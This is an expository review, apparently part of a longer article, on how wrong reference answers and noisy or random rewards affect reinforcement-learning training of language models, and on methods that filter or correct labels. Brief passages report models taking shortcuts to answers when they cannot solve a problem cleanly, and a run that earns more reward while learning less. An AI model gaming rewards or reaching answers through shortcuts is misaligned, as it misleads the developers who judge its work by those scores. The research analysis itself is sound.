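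Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 DeepScaleR problems, some with wrong reference answers. They made these answers wrong by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 and randomly changing the sign. They compared this with training the same model on a single problem, repeated to fill each batch, and with training it on a reward for format alone.

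| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems, all labels original | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| 1,209 problems, 60% of labels wrong | 71.8% | 34.6% |
| 1,209 problems, 90% of labels wrong | 67.8% | 31.2% |
| One problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Format reward only | 65.0% | 28.7% |

The small loss with 60% wrong labels is less surprising given the result for one problem. If a single problem works nearly as well as 1,209, this model doesn't need many correct labels, and the 480 or so that remained were plenty. The roughly 120 correct labels that remained at 90% should also have been plenty, but the model did worse than with one problem. The wrong labels must therefore have done some harm, either by reinforcing mistakes or by using up most of the training steps. Runs with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, gave the same ordering on MATH-500, but on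 the average of six tests, the PPO run with 60% wrong labels scored slightly higher than the one with a single problem (34.6% against 33.8%).

### One problem with four labels

The single problem asks for a wind speed, given that the pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the speed. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset stores 12.8. Wang and colleagues trained the model on this problem with four different labels.

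| Label | How often the untrained model gave it | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | 57.8% | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 12.8 (stored) | 6.3% | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 | Sometimes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| 929,725 | Practically never | 64.4% | 9.6% |

The model learned to answer 4 but never 929,725. On MATH-500, it scored 7.4 points lower after training with the reachable wrong label (4) than with the unreachable one (929,725), as the advantages in the hexagon example would predict. On AIME 2024, the two scores were almost equal. This is the most direct comparison of reachable and unreachable labels here, but it uses only one training problem, and the scores come from the best checkpoint for each test.

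The stored label, 12.8, was also a wrong answer that the policy could produce, but it did no visible harm. A rollout that ends in 12.8 has probably set up the right equation and taken the cube root carelessly, so nearly all the rewarded reasoning was sound. The harm a wrong label does seems to depend on the reasoning that leads to it as well as on how often the policy produces it.

The model gained 28 points on MATH-500 even though it never matched the training label. Wang and colleagues' training objective included a bonus for varied output, which alone raised the score to 63.4% within 20 steps. They suspect that the bonus mostly corrected the format of the model's responses. Before training, the model boxed its answer in only about 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and around 40% ended in repeated text.

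One of the 1,209 problems, a geometry question, had a label that was already wrong in the dataset and that the model almost never produced. Training on this problem alone added 18 points. A correctly labeled problem that was too hard for the model added 9, while most of the other problems tested added around 30 or more. So even a useless label can look fairly good if the gain is measured from the untrained score.

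### Training on labels that are all wrong

Zhu and Kang took the incorrect labels from *Spurious Rewards*, removed those that turned out to be correct, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the same model trained on clean data.

Training on the wrong labels also worked no better than training with a format reward, and on some tests it scored up to 5.6 points lower. Using random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels did more harm. Zhu and Kang stopped that run early, after two passes through the data, and the model was already 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score.

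With one attempt at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model, but with several attempts it fell up to 6.1 points behind. Training on clean labels increased the number of problems the model could solve. But the model trained on wrong labels earned far more reward during training, so a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the worse run.

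Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct labels in different proportions. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, and they conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend is convincing, but the result at 10% isn't strong evidence on its own. On MATH-500, 1.5 points is seven or eight problems, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of nearly 2 points from chance alone. For AIME, they report the loss from all-wrong labels as 10.0 points in one comparison and 11.4 in another.

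Response length gives some further support. Responses on AIME averaged 1,343 tokens with clean labels, 76 fewer with 10% wrong labels, and 932 with all labels wrong.

They found similar losses from natural human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

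### Tolerance varies with the model and the subject

Like Zhu and Kang, Rahman and colleagues used the model's own most frequent wrong answer as the wrong label, but they tested Qwen and Llama models on three subjects. Most runs used 2,048 training problems. With up to 30% wrong labels, most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above.

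Qwen also got worse on graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island in a grid, when 50% or more of the reference answers were wrong. These puzzles are rare in pretraining data, so Qwen's tolerance seems to come from what it has already learned rather than from its architecture.

Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model even when 70% of the labels were wrong. With the same share of wrong labels, a model that had the fine-tuning but not the extra pretraining did not improve meaningfully. Developers therefore can't assume that a tolerance measured on Qwen2.5-Math holds for a model with weaker pretraining, or even for a topic that Qwen2.5-Math knows less well.

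The experiment also left out some of the hardest cases, problems on which the model had only mistakes to reinforce. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts before training, so every wrong label fell on a problem that the model could sometimes solve.

### What do random rewards measure?

It is surprising that a model improves when its rewards are random, as in a coin toss, because valid and invalid solutions are equally likely to be rewarded. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The researchers argue that clipping favors habits that are already common, such as writing Python. In their main test, runs without clipping did not show the same gain over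 650 steps, although with other random seeds some of these runs improved and others declined by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on this effect and found it too small for the model to learn anything from it. They also observed gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

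Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, reconstructs the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random or incorrect rewards it improved only slightly and erratically, if at all.

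*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had newly learned to solve.

Memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining. They trained an earlier and a later version on the same rollouts and random rewards, 16 times each. When the rollouts came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

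In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever exceeded 23%. The training data contained no problems and therefore no correct answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

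Individual runs with random rewards varied widely. In one set of 16 runs, the later version of OLMo 2 started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, but the average gain was 4.5 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence for or against a benefit from random rewards.

None of this shows that training tolerates wrong labels, because random rewards don't favor any answer, whereas a wrong label that the model can reach rewards the same mistake every time. Random rewards are more useful as a control. If a method beats them, the model has learned something from it that it couldn't have learned from random rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (ICML 2026) recommends using them this way and testing several model families.

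### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the apparent tolerance comes from low starting scores. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on 90% wrong labels kept 74% of the average gain over the untrained model. But the format reward alone accounts for 11.1 of the 18.3 points gained with the original labels. Of the remaining 7.2 points, the run with 90% wrong labels kept only 2.5, or 35%, while the run with 60% wrong labels still kept 82%.

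Lv and colleagues' starting score of 5% is also suspiciously low. Zhu and Kang identify the test as MATH-500, on which Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before training. Much of the rise to 72% may therefore have come from the model giving answers in a form the checker could read. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same concern about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

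How serious a loss looks also depends on the model's starting score. With one attempt per problem, Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong labels did about as well on MATH-500 as the untrained model. This suggests that clean labels added only about 9 points in their setup and that wrong labels removed nearly all of that gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, clean labels added about 29 points, so a 9-point loss would have been less than a third of the gain.

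Zhu and Kang attribute the gains from incorrect labels to correct answers hidden among them. These probably helped, but they may not account for much of the gains. Incorrect labels trailed correct ones by 5.0 points on MATH-500 in *Spurious Rewards* and by 9.0 after the cleaning, so the hidden correct answers explain about 4 points if the two setups are otherwise comparable. They can't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't use labels.

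Flipped rewards are a different kind of error from wrong labels. When 40% of rewards flip at random, a correct solution earns a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. The difference, *J*, is 0.2 on every problem, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts slow learning in the right direction. If 40% of labels are wrong, *J* is 1 on the correctly labeled problems and zero or negative on the rest. Lv and colleagues' result fits the theory's prediction for flipped rewards, but it doesn't show what happens on a problem whose label is wrong throughout training.

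Some of the disagreement is over what counts as robust. Rahman and colleagues call training robust when results with 30% wrong labels stay close to those with clean labels, while Zhu and Kang count any measurable loss as a failure, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could fit both descriptions. The results at higher noise are harder to reconcile, because Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen kept its gains in mathematics with 70% wrong labels. They used smaller models than Zhu and Kang for most of these runs, and different training problems. They also relied on the stored references to decide which answers were wrong, so some of their wrong labels could be correct, as in *Spurious Rewards*.

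### A few percent of natural errors

A developer is more likely to have a dataset with 2% or 5% wrong labels than one with 60%. The lowest level at which Zhu and Kang report a loss is 10%, where it is 1.5 points. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the share of wrong labels, it would be about half a point at 3%.

A loss that small would be very hard to measure. Two models that score around 80% would each have to answer roughly 50,000 independent questions before a half-point difference between them was statistically significant. Variation between training runs would make the loss even harder to detect. An ordinary comparison on MATH-500 or AIME would therefore probably show no effect from 3% wrong labels, even if there were one.

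Natural errors may also do less harm than artificial ones. Zhu and Kang, like Rahman and colleagues, used the model's own wrong answers as labels, and the model is about as likely to produce those as any wrong label. Many natural errors come from misplaced commas, missing figures or badly extracted answers, and a policy will rarely match those. The two natural errors that Wang and colleagues trained on separately are consistent with this. One was a rounding error that did no visible harm, and the other was a label that the model almost never produced.

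The overall percentage of wrong labels can be misleading, though, because problems that the policy always solves stop contributing to the update. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong labels and the policy sometimes matches 15 of those labels. Early in training, the policy also solves 600 correctly labeled problems on some attempts but not others, so the mislabeled ones make up 2.4% of the problems that contribute to the update. Later, the policy has mastered most of the 600, and only 100 still produce a mixture of matches and misses. If it still sometimes matches the 15 wrong labels, those problems now make up 13% of the ones that contribute, which is more than the 10% at which Zhu and Kang's losses began.

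## Can wrong reference answers be filtered out or corrected?

A developer can discard suspicious problems before training, or replace reference answers and adjust rewards during training. Checking every reference answer by hand is rarely feasible, so most of these methods compare the reference answers with models' answers. They work poorly when the models give the same wrong answer as the reference.

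### Keeping problems that a model can match

For *Big-Math*, Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write 64 solutions to each problem, about 30 million in total. Llama-3.1-405B wrote another five to eight for each problem in a smaller, already filtered set. *Big-Math* kept a problem if any of these solutions matched its reference answer. It exempted HARP (a set of American competition problems), Omni-MATH, MATH and GSM8K from this test because these sources store their answers separately.

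They admit that the filter can accept a wrong label because it is a common mistake or because the models saw it in training, and that it can reject correct labels for the hardest problems because the models can't solve them. They suggest using a stronger model that specializes in mathematics.

A wrong label passes easily when the smaller model gets 64 attempts. If the model gives the wrong answer in 5% of its solutions, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 will match the label. If it gives that answer in only 1%, the chance is 47%.

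Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong labels, and the models match 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong label | 10 | 40 |

Filtering reduces the share of wrong labels from 5% to 1.3%. But 83% of the discarded problems had correct labels, and these were the hardest problems in the dataset. The ten wrong labels that remain are all reachable.

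The filter also helps training less than one might expect from the drop to 1.3%. If the policy matches the same labels as the filtering models, the 40 discarded wrong labels would never have produced a reward. Without the filter, the policy would have learned through GRPO from the same 770 problems, including the same ten wrong labels. The filter mainly saves computation, but the policy never gets to try the 190 hard problems after it has improved.

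*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe from Nvidia, reduces that drawback by filtering again after every epoch, or pass through the data. It drops problems with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, but puts each dropped hard problem back with a probability of 10%. About 90% of the training samples then contribute to the update. A hard problem can return once the policy has a chance of solving it, but a problem with a wrong reference answer that the policy cannot reach can also return.

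### Pass-rate windows and re-extracted answers

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, also set an upper limit on the pass rate. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from NuminaMath and MATH, and kept problems with a pass rate above 0 but below 0.3, so one to four responses had to match the reference answer. They wanted to remove both problems with wrong reference answers and very easy problems, and about 30,000 problems remained.

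The upper limit on pass rate can favor wrong labels. In the earlier hexagon example, 10 of 16 rollouts end in the correct answer, 720, and two end in 540. With the correct label, the pass rate is 63%, so the filter drops the problem as too easy. If the label is 540, the pass rate is 13% and the filter keeps the problem.

The same thing can happen across a dataset. Suppose that 770 problems passed the first filter, as in the example above, and that ten of them have wrong labels. Three quarters of the correctly labeled problems have five or more matches, while all ten mislabeled ones have between one and four. The window then keeps 190 correctly labeled problems and all ten mislabeled ones. Wrong labels again make up 5% of the dataset, and the policy can now produce every one of those wrong answers.

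Checking a reference answer against a written solution doesn't depend on whether a model can solve the problem. Song and Zheng did this with Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares mathematical answers. The check can catch a reference answer copied from the wrong line, but if the solution itself is wrong, the extracted answer will match the wrong reference answer.

Extraction can also introduce errors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on generated solutions, and reports that performance fell when the developers rejected solutions that disagreed with answers extracted from the source documents. Some of the rejected solutions were probably correct. Requiring at least half of eight independent solutions to agree with each other helped, and the exact threshold mattered little. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, but the result suggests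 that extracted answers can be less reliable than a strong model's consensus.

### When most solutions contradict the label

A match with the stored answer is better evidence that the answer is correct when it comes from a stronger model. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that smaller models fail, draws on DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. It includes only problems for which at least one frontier model reproduced the stored answer, to make sure that they are hard and not just mislabeled. This filter still requires only one match, so it doesn't measure how many solutions disagreed.

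*Magistral* also uses disagreement between models' answers and reference answers. Mistral first had an older model, Mistral Large 2, write 16 solutions to each problem, and dropped the problems it never solved or solved too often. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest, then used it to grade the entire original set again. This second pass was meant to recover hard problems that had looked unsolvable only because the older model was too weak.

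After dropping the problems that were still too easy or unsolved, they also removed those where a majority of the 16 solutions gave the same answer, which differed from the label. This rule catches wrong labels that other filters miss. For example, two solutions to the hexagon problem match its wrong label of 540, so the problem passes both the one-match test and the pass-rate window. But ten of the 16 solutions give 720, so the majority rule removes it.

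The rule can also remove good problems. Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h, and the task is to find its average speed. The answer is 40 km/h, but many solvers average the two speeds and get 45. If nine of 16 solutions make this mistake, the rule discards the problem, even though its reference answer is correct and the policy could have learned from it.

In the example with 770 problems, suppose the majority rule catches eight of the ten wrong labels and wrongly removes 19 of the 760 correctly labeled problems. Then only 0.3% of the remaining labels are wrong. The filtering is worthwhile if the grader is strong enough to make so few mistakes. It's hard to tell whether that was true for *Magistral*, because the reported counts combine all the difficulty filters, which reduced 501,000 problems to 38,000.

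*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) treats a label as possibly ambiguous or wrong when a strong model always fails to match it, and also when a weak model consistently matches it. The paper's explanation for the second case is that the weak model may have memorized the flawed answer in earlier training. Weak models also match the labels of easy problems, so consistent matches are suspicious mainly when a stronger model gives a different answer.

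### Replacing labels during training

Filtering fixes the decision before training, when the policy is at its weakest. Yang and colleagues instead correct labels as the policy improves, using a method called *online label refinement*. It relies on the early rise in accuracy that they saw even on mislabeled problems. The algorithm works as follows:

1. In each epoch, it records the most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that gave it.
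2. For the first few epochs, it leaves all the labels alone while this history builds up.
3. It then fits a straight line to the recorded shares and checks that the slope exceeds a threshold, so that support for the majority answer is growing.
4. It checks that the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority so far.
5. If a problem passes both checks, the majority answer replaces its label when the program calculates rewards. Otherwise the stored label still applies.

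In most of the tests, waiting five epochs and using a slope threshold of 0.05 worked best. Suppose the hexagon problem is labeled 540, and 720 appears in 8, 9, 10, 11 and then 12 of 16 rollouts over five epochs. The share of rollouts answering 720 grows by 0.0625 per epoch, which is above the threshold, so 720 replaces 540 as the label.

The slope test can leave a wrong label in place because most rollouts gave the right answer from the start. If 14 of the 16 rollouts already gave the right answer, 720, in the first epoch, support could grow by only two more rollouts, and the slope would probably stay below the threshold.

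Yang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 *DAPO* problems and made between 10% and 90% of the labels wrong. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests.

| Wrong labels | Unreachable: GRPO | Unreachable: with refinement | Reachable: GRPO | Reachable: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
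| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in all ten comparisons, by 3.6 points on average with unreachable labels and 3.9 with reachable ones. The size of any single gain is less certain. With reachable labels, refinement scored higher when 50% of the labels were wrong than when 30% were, which suggests that scores can vary by several points between runs by chance. With 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, refinement still added 5.6 points for unreachable labels and 3.6 for reachable ones.

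Most of the algorithm's replacements were correct. When half the labels were wrong and reachable, the majority answer was correct for more than 90% of the problems that passed both checks, compared with less than 70% of the others. Removing either check lowered the accuracy of the replacements by about 20%.

Labels were still useful when half of them were wrong, provided the algorithm could correct some of them. Training only on majority answers, with no stored labels, averaged 36.9%, slightly better than plain GRPO with half the labels wrong. Refining the labels scored at least five points higher than either method.

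A standard method from image classification keeps the examples with the smallest training loss, since a classifier usually fits correct labels first. The method failed badly with GRPO, where a small loss often means that all the rollouts matched the reference answer or none did, so it selects problems that provide no training signal. With reachable wrong labels, the model trained this way scored 18.1%, worse than the untrained model.

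In the experiment, the reachable wrong labels came from the policy's current mistakes, so they could change as the policy changed. Wrong labels in a real dataset stay the same, which might make the correct answer less likely to gain support.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework that includes the method and adds a safeguard in a second version. This version also tracks support for the current label and replaces it only if the new answer is ahead by a set margin. Between training rounds, it writes accepted changes to a new dataset, along with a record of each change, so a developer can inspect them. The largest gains the paper reports for refinement are the same as in the original experiments, so they probably don't add independent evidence.

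### Buying the labels that matter most

Using majority answers as labels is risky when nothing corrects the wrong ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang et al.) traces the collapse of majority-vote training to its wrong labels and proposes obtaining correct labels for only some of the problems.

The method, CARE, chooses these problems with two small classifiers that use information from the rollouts, such as response lengths, the distribution of answers and the model's internal activations. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct, and CARE uses the answers it estimates to be most reliable as labels with a reduced weight. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how far a wrong majority label would distort the advantages. CARE buys labels for the problems with the largest expected distortion and drops the rest.

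The team tested this on *DAPO* problems with a budget that covered 20% of the labels. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% bought at random, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% bought by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All stored labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

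Buying labels for randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, because the other 80% of the problems still had majority labels, many of them wrong. Results improved when the team dropped those problems and trained only on the ones with bought labels. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from leaving out unreliable labels, which a developer can do without buying new ones.

The labels bought in this experiment were the dataset's stored answers, which the team treated as correct. A developer whose dataset contains wrong answers would have to pay for real checks, but the same ranking could help decide which labels to check first.

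### Correcting the reward instead of the label

Some methods leave the labels alone and adjust the rewards for an estimated error rate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model each reward as a true reward that sometimes flips at random. A wrong solution earns a reward with probability ρ⁺, and a correct one fails to earn it with probability ρ⁻. If *r* is the observed reward, the following quantity equals the true reward on average:

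$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

The denominator is the *J* from the theory of competing solutions. If ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14.

When every rollout on a problem has the same error rates and *J* is positive, this correction can't change which rollouts are reinforced. It multiplies all the differences in reward by the same factor, which only gives the group more weight. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel this extra weight unless the correction came after the division.

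El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped rewards at known rates, and their method recovered the lost performance. A one-billion-parameter Llama model did better than with accurate rewards, which they suggest may be a regularizing effect. They then used existing reward models, which are trained to judge answers, and estimated their error rates from data. Correcting for these errors improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. These gains came from correcting for the reward models' errors in judging answers, not for wrong reference answers.

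Wrong labels violate the method's assumptions. For the hexagon problem labeled 540, ρ⁻ is 1 and ρ⁺ is one third, so *J* is −0.33, as before. With these rates, the formula turns a reward of 1 into −2 and a reward of 0 into +1, which correctly favors the rollouts that answer 720. But a developer who knew these rates would already know the label was wrong and could replace it. El Mansouri and colleagues' convergence result also assumes that *J* is positive.

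A developer would more likely estimate one pair of rates for the whole dataset. In the earlier example where 10% of the labels were wrong and reachable, the average *J* was about 0.87. Dividing updates by this average makes all of them about 15% larger, including those that reinforce 540.

Zhu and Kang tested whether better algorithms can make up for wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of its labels wrong, using five alternatives to plain GRPO:

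- PGFC, one of two reward corrections by Cai and colleagues (2025), which assume independent errors and known error rates
- Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation
- TIS, which corrects for differences between the software that writes the rollouts and the software that trains on them, here with dynamic sampling
- *DAPO*, with dynamic sampling and looser limits on increases in a token's probability
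- SAPO, which adapts those limits during training

All five algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels. None beat plain GRPO trained on the same noisy labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark. This criterion is strict, since an algorithm could gain a lot on one benchmark and still fail it. But the algorithms also failed to increase the number of problems that the model could solve in several attempts.

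The result for PGFC is the most informative, because none of the other four methods was designed for noisy rewards, and Zhu and Kang gave PGFC the true error rates, which a developer would have to estimate. PGFC also failed to help consistently with the natural errors in the database-query dataset BIRD, where models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected data. The test did not include online label refinement, which can change the answer that earns the reward on each problem.

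### Replace the label or discard the problem?

If a developer replaced every label with the majority answer, the new error rate would equal the share of problems on which the majority was wrong. If the majority were right on 80% of problems, 20% of the labels would be wrong. This would be a large improvement for a dataset that started with 50% wrong labels but would quadruple the errors in one that started with 5%.

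Online label refinement is more selective, but the same limit applies. Suppose it replaces the labels of 400 problems with answers that are 95% correct. If 5% of the original labels were wrong, 20 of the 400 labels would be wrong both before and after. The new errors would also do more harm, because each would be the policy's most common answer. Yang and colleagues tested no noise level below 10%, so their gains may not carry over to a dataset with a few percent of natural errors.

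Discarding a problem with a disputed reference answer is safer than correcting the answer, because a mistake loses only that problem. *Magistral* discards such problems in mathematics but not in programming. When solutions to a programming problem agreed on a test's output but none passed the test, Mistral's team assumed the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common result.

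When a model's answer differs from the label, a person or a more reliable model can also check the problem. Suppose 20 labels in a dataset of 1,000 problems are wrong, and a model gets 90% of the correctly labeled problems right and matches 5% of the wrong labels. Its answers would differ from about 117 labels, of which only 19 would be wrong. Replacing all 117 labels with the model's answers would introduce 98 errors and fix at most 19, and discarding the problems would lose 98 correctly labeled ones that the model could still learn from. Checking them would find nearly all the wrong labels, and at the same rates, a dataset the size of DAPO-Math-17K would require checking about 2,000 problems.

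## Do these remedies hold as models get stronger?

Checking disputed labels takes less work as models improve, because a stronger model disagrees with fewer correct labels. The effect on guessing is less certain. On a fixed dataset, a stronger policy solves more problems properly and earns less of its reward by luck. But problems it always solves no longer contribute to training, so developers replace them with harder ones, and on the hardest problems a guess may again be the only way to earn reward.

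### Stronger policies and harder problems

By the earlier formula, at a guess rate of 5%, lucky answers account for about 5% of the reward on problems that the policy properly solves half the time, but 83% on problems it solves 1% of the time. Switching to harder problems as the policy improves can therefore raise this share again. The guess rate may rise too, because a stronger policy can rule out more candidates before guessing. At a guess rate of 20%, lucky answers account for 64% of the reward on problems that the policy properly solves 10% of the time.

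Those figures are calculations, but Ren and colleagues measured something close to both effects in finished models. When GPT-4.1 failed to solve a problem cleanly, it took a shortcut 64% of the time, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This rate fell as accuracy rose across models (r = −0.86). However, more of the stronger models' shortcuts reached the correct answer, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-4.1.

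Harder questions offset much of the improvement from stronger models. For the strongest current model in each family, the judge flagged 16.1% of solutions to competition problems and 26.3% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. The second rate is close to the 28.3% flagged on competition problems across all eleven models, including the weak ones. These are test results, and none of the training studies followed one policy as its problems got harder.

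Some training recipes already select hard problems. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) filtered DeepMath-103k, a mathematics dataset, and kept only the problems that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly in at most 6 of 128 attempts. The team set aside 1,000 never-solved problems for testing, which left 10,776 for training. If the model can't solve a problem but guesses its answer 2% of the time, it will average two or three matches in 128 attempts, so the filter will usually keep the problem.

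### Wrong labels among the failures

Wrong labels account for a larger share of a policy's failures as it improves, even if their number stays the same. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the policy never produces them, it will be marked wrong on those problems however much it improves.

| Correctly labeled problems solved | Failures per 1,000 problems | Share of failures due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
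| 60% | 430 | 12% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Sampling rules that favor failed problems therefore select more mislabeled problems as the model improves. *Kimi k1.5* samples problems in proportion to the policy's failure rate, which gives wrong labels the share in the last column unless another filter removes them first. At 95%, half of all rollouts would go to problems that cannot be solved as labeled. Reachable wrong labels do more harm and get nearly the same extra weight.

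*Nemotron-Cascade* limits the drift toward mislabeled problems by returning only about a tenth of the problems that the policy always failed to the next epoch. Each problem that the policy always solved returns with a probability of 1%, in case the policy forgets how to solve it. Suppose the policy always solves 800 of 1,000 problems, solves 100 half the time and never solves the other 100, of which 50 have wrong labels that it cannot match. Sampling in proportion to failure would spend a third of the draws on wrong labels. The *Nemotron-Cascade* rule would leave about 118 problems for the next epoch, of which only five, or 4%, would be mislabeled. However, only five of the 50 correctly labeled problems that the policy never solves would return.

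By the same arithmetic, stronger models reduce the work of checking labels. A person has to examine between eight and nine disputed problems for each wrong label found if the model solves 60% of the correctly labeled problems, but only about two if it solves 95%.

Wrong reference answers can also become more concentrated in tests made of problems a model fails. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* built such a test from 1,382 problems in the cleaned version of Omni-MATH that the Qwen model had failed in every attempt. Ballon and colleagues' sample implied that at least 37 reference answers in that cleaned version, or 0.9%, were wrong or incomplete. If the Qwen model never matched any of those answers, all of them would be in the harder test and make up about 2.7% of it.

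### Why filters age

A filter based on models' answers depends on what those models could do at the time. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), which selects problems for training on worked solutions, first removed those that Qwen3-8B reliably solved without a chain of thought. It then gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model five attempts at each remaining problem, with a chain of thought, and removed the problems judged unsolvable from these attempts. The second step cut the set from 815,300 problems to 459,600. The removed problems probably include some with wrong labels or ambiguous questions, but also sound ones that were too hard for that model. A stronger policy could learn from the sound ones, but a developer who downloads only the filtered set won't have them.

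Rahman and colleagues avoided this by drawing 16 new responses to each problem for every model they trained. Rules based on wording need less upkeep, because the number of answers a question allows doesn't depend on the policy. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* combines such rules with a comparison of strong and weak models, which helps show whether a problem needs deeper reasoning. The results of that comparison will change as both kinds of model improve.

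Guessing tests become harder to interpret as models get stronger, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, deleted the chains of thought of four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and forced them to answer immediately. The models still got 13% to 33% of MATH-500 right, and the largest model scored highest. On AIME, the largest model's accuracy fell to zero.

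Claude Opus 4.5 answers about 45% of a set of mostly easy competition problems correctly when it has to reply immediately, and about 51% when its answer comes after filler text such as the numbers from 1 to 300. On MATH and on past AIME and AMC problems, its immediate answers are right 80% to 90% of the time regardless of difficulty, which suggests it has memorized many of them.

If a developer ran the *Kimi k1.5* test with a model like this, eight attempts would remove at least 45% of the first set and most of the older competition problems, including problems the model had solved without writing out its reasoning. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* uses small models, which have the opposite fault because they may miss answers that a stronger policy can guess. The number of problems removed with eight attempts therefore depends on which model does the guessing.

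He and colleagues also explain why a silent answer can be a real solution. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes something. They trained small transformers to multiply a long list of elements in order without a chain of thought. Models with two layers kept track of about 8 elements, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers allow, an immediate answer must come from memory or a guess. But nobody knows how many steps ordinary mathematics problems need.

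### Paying for good reasoning

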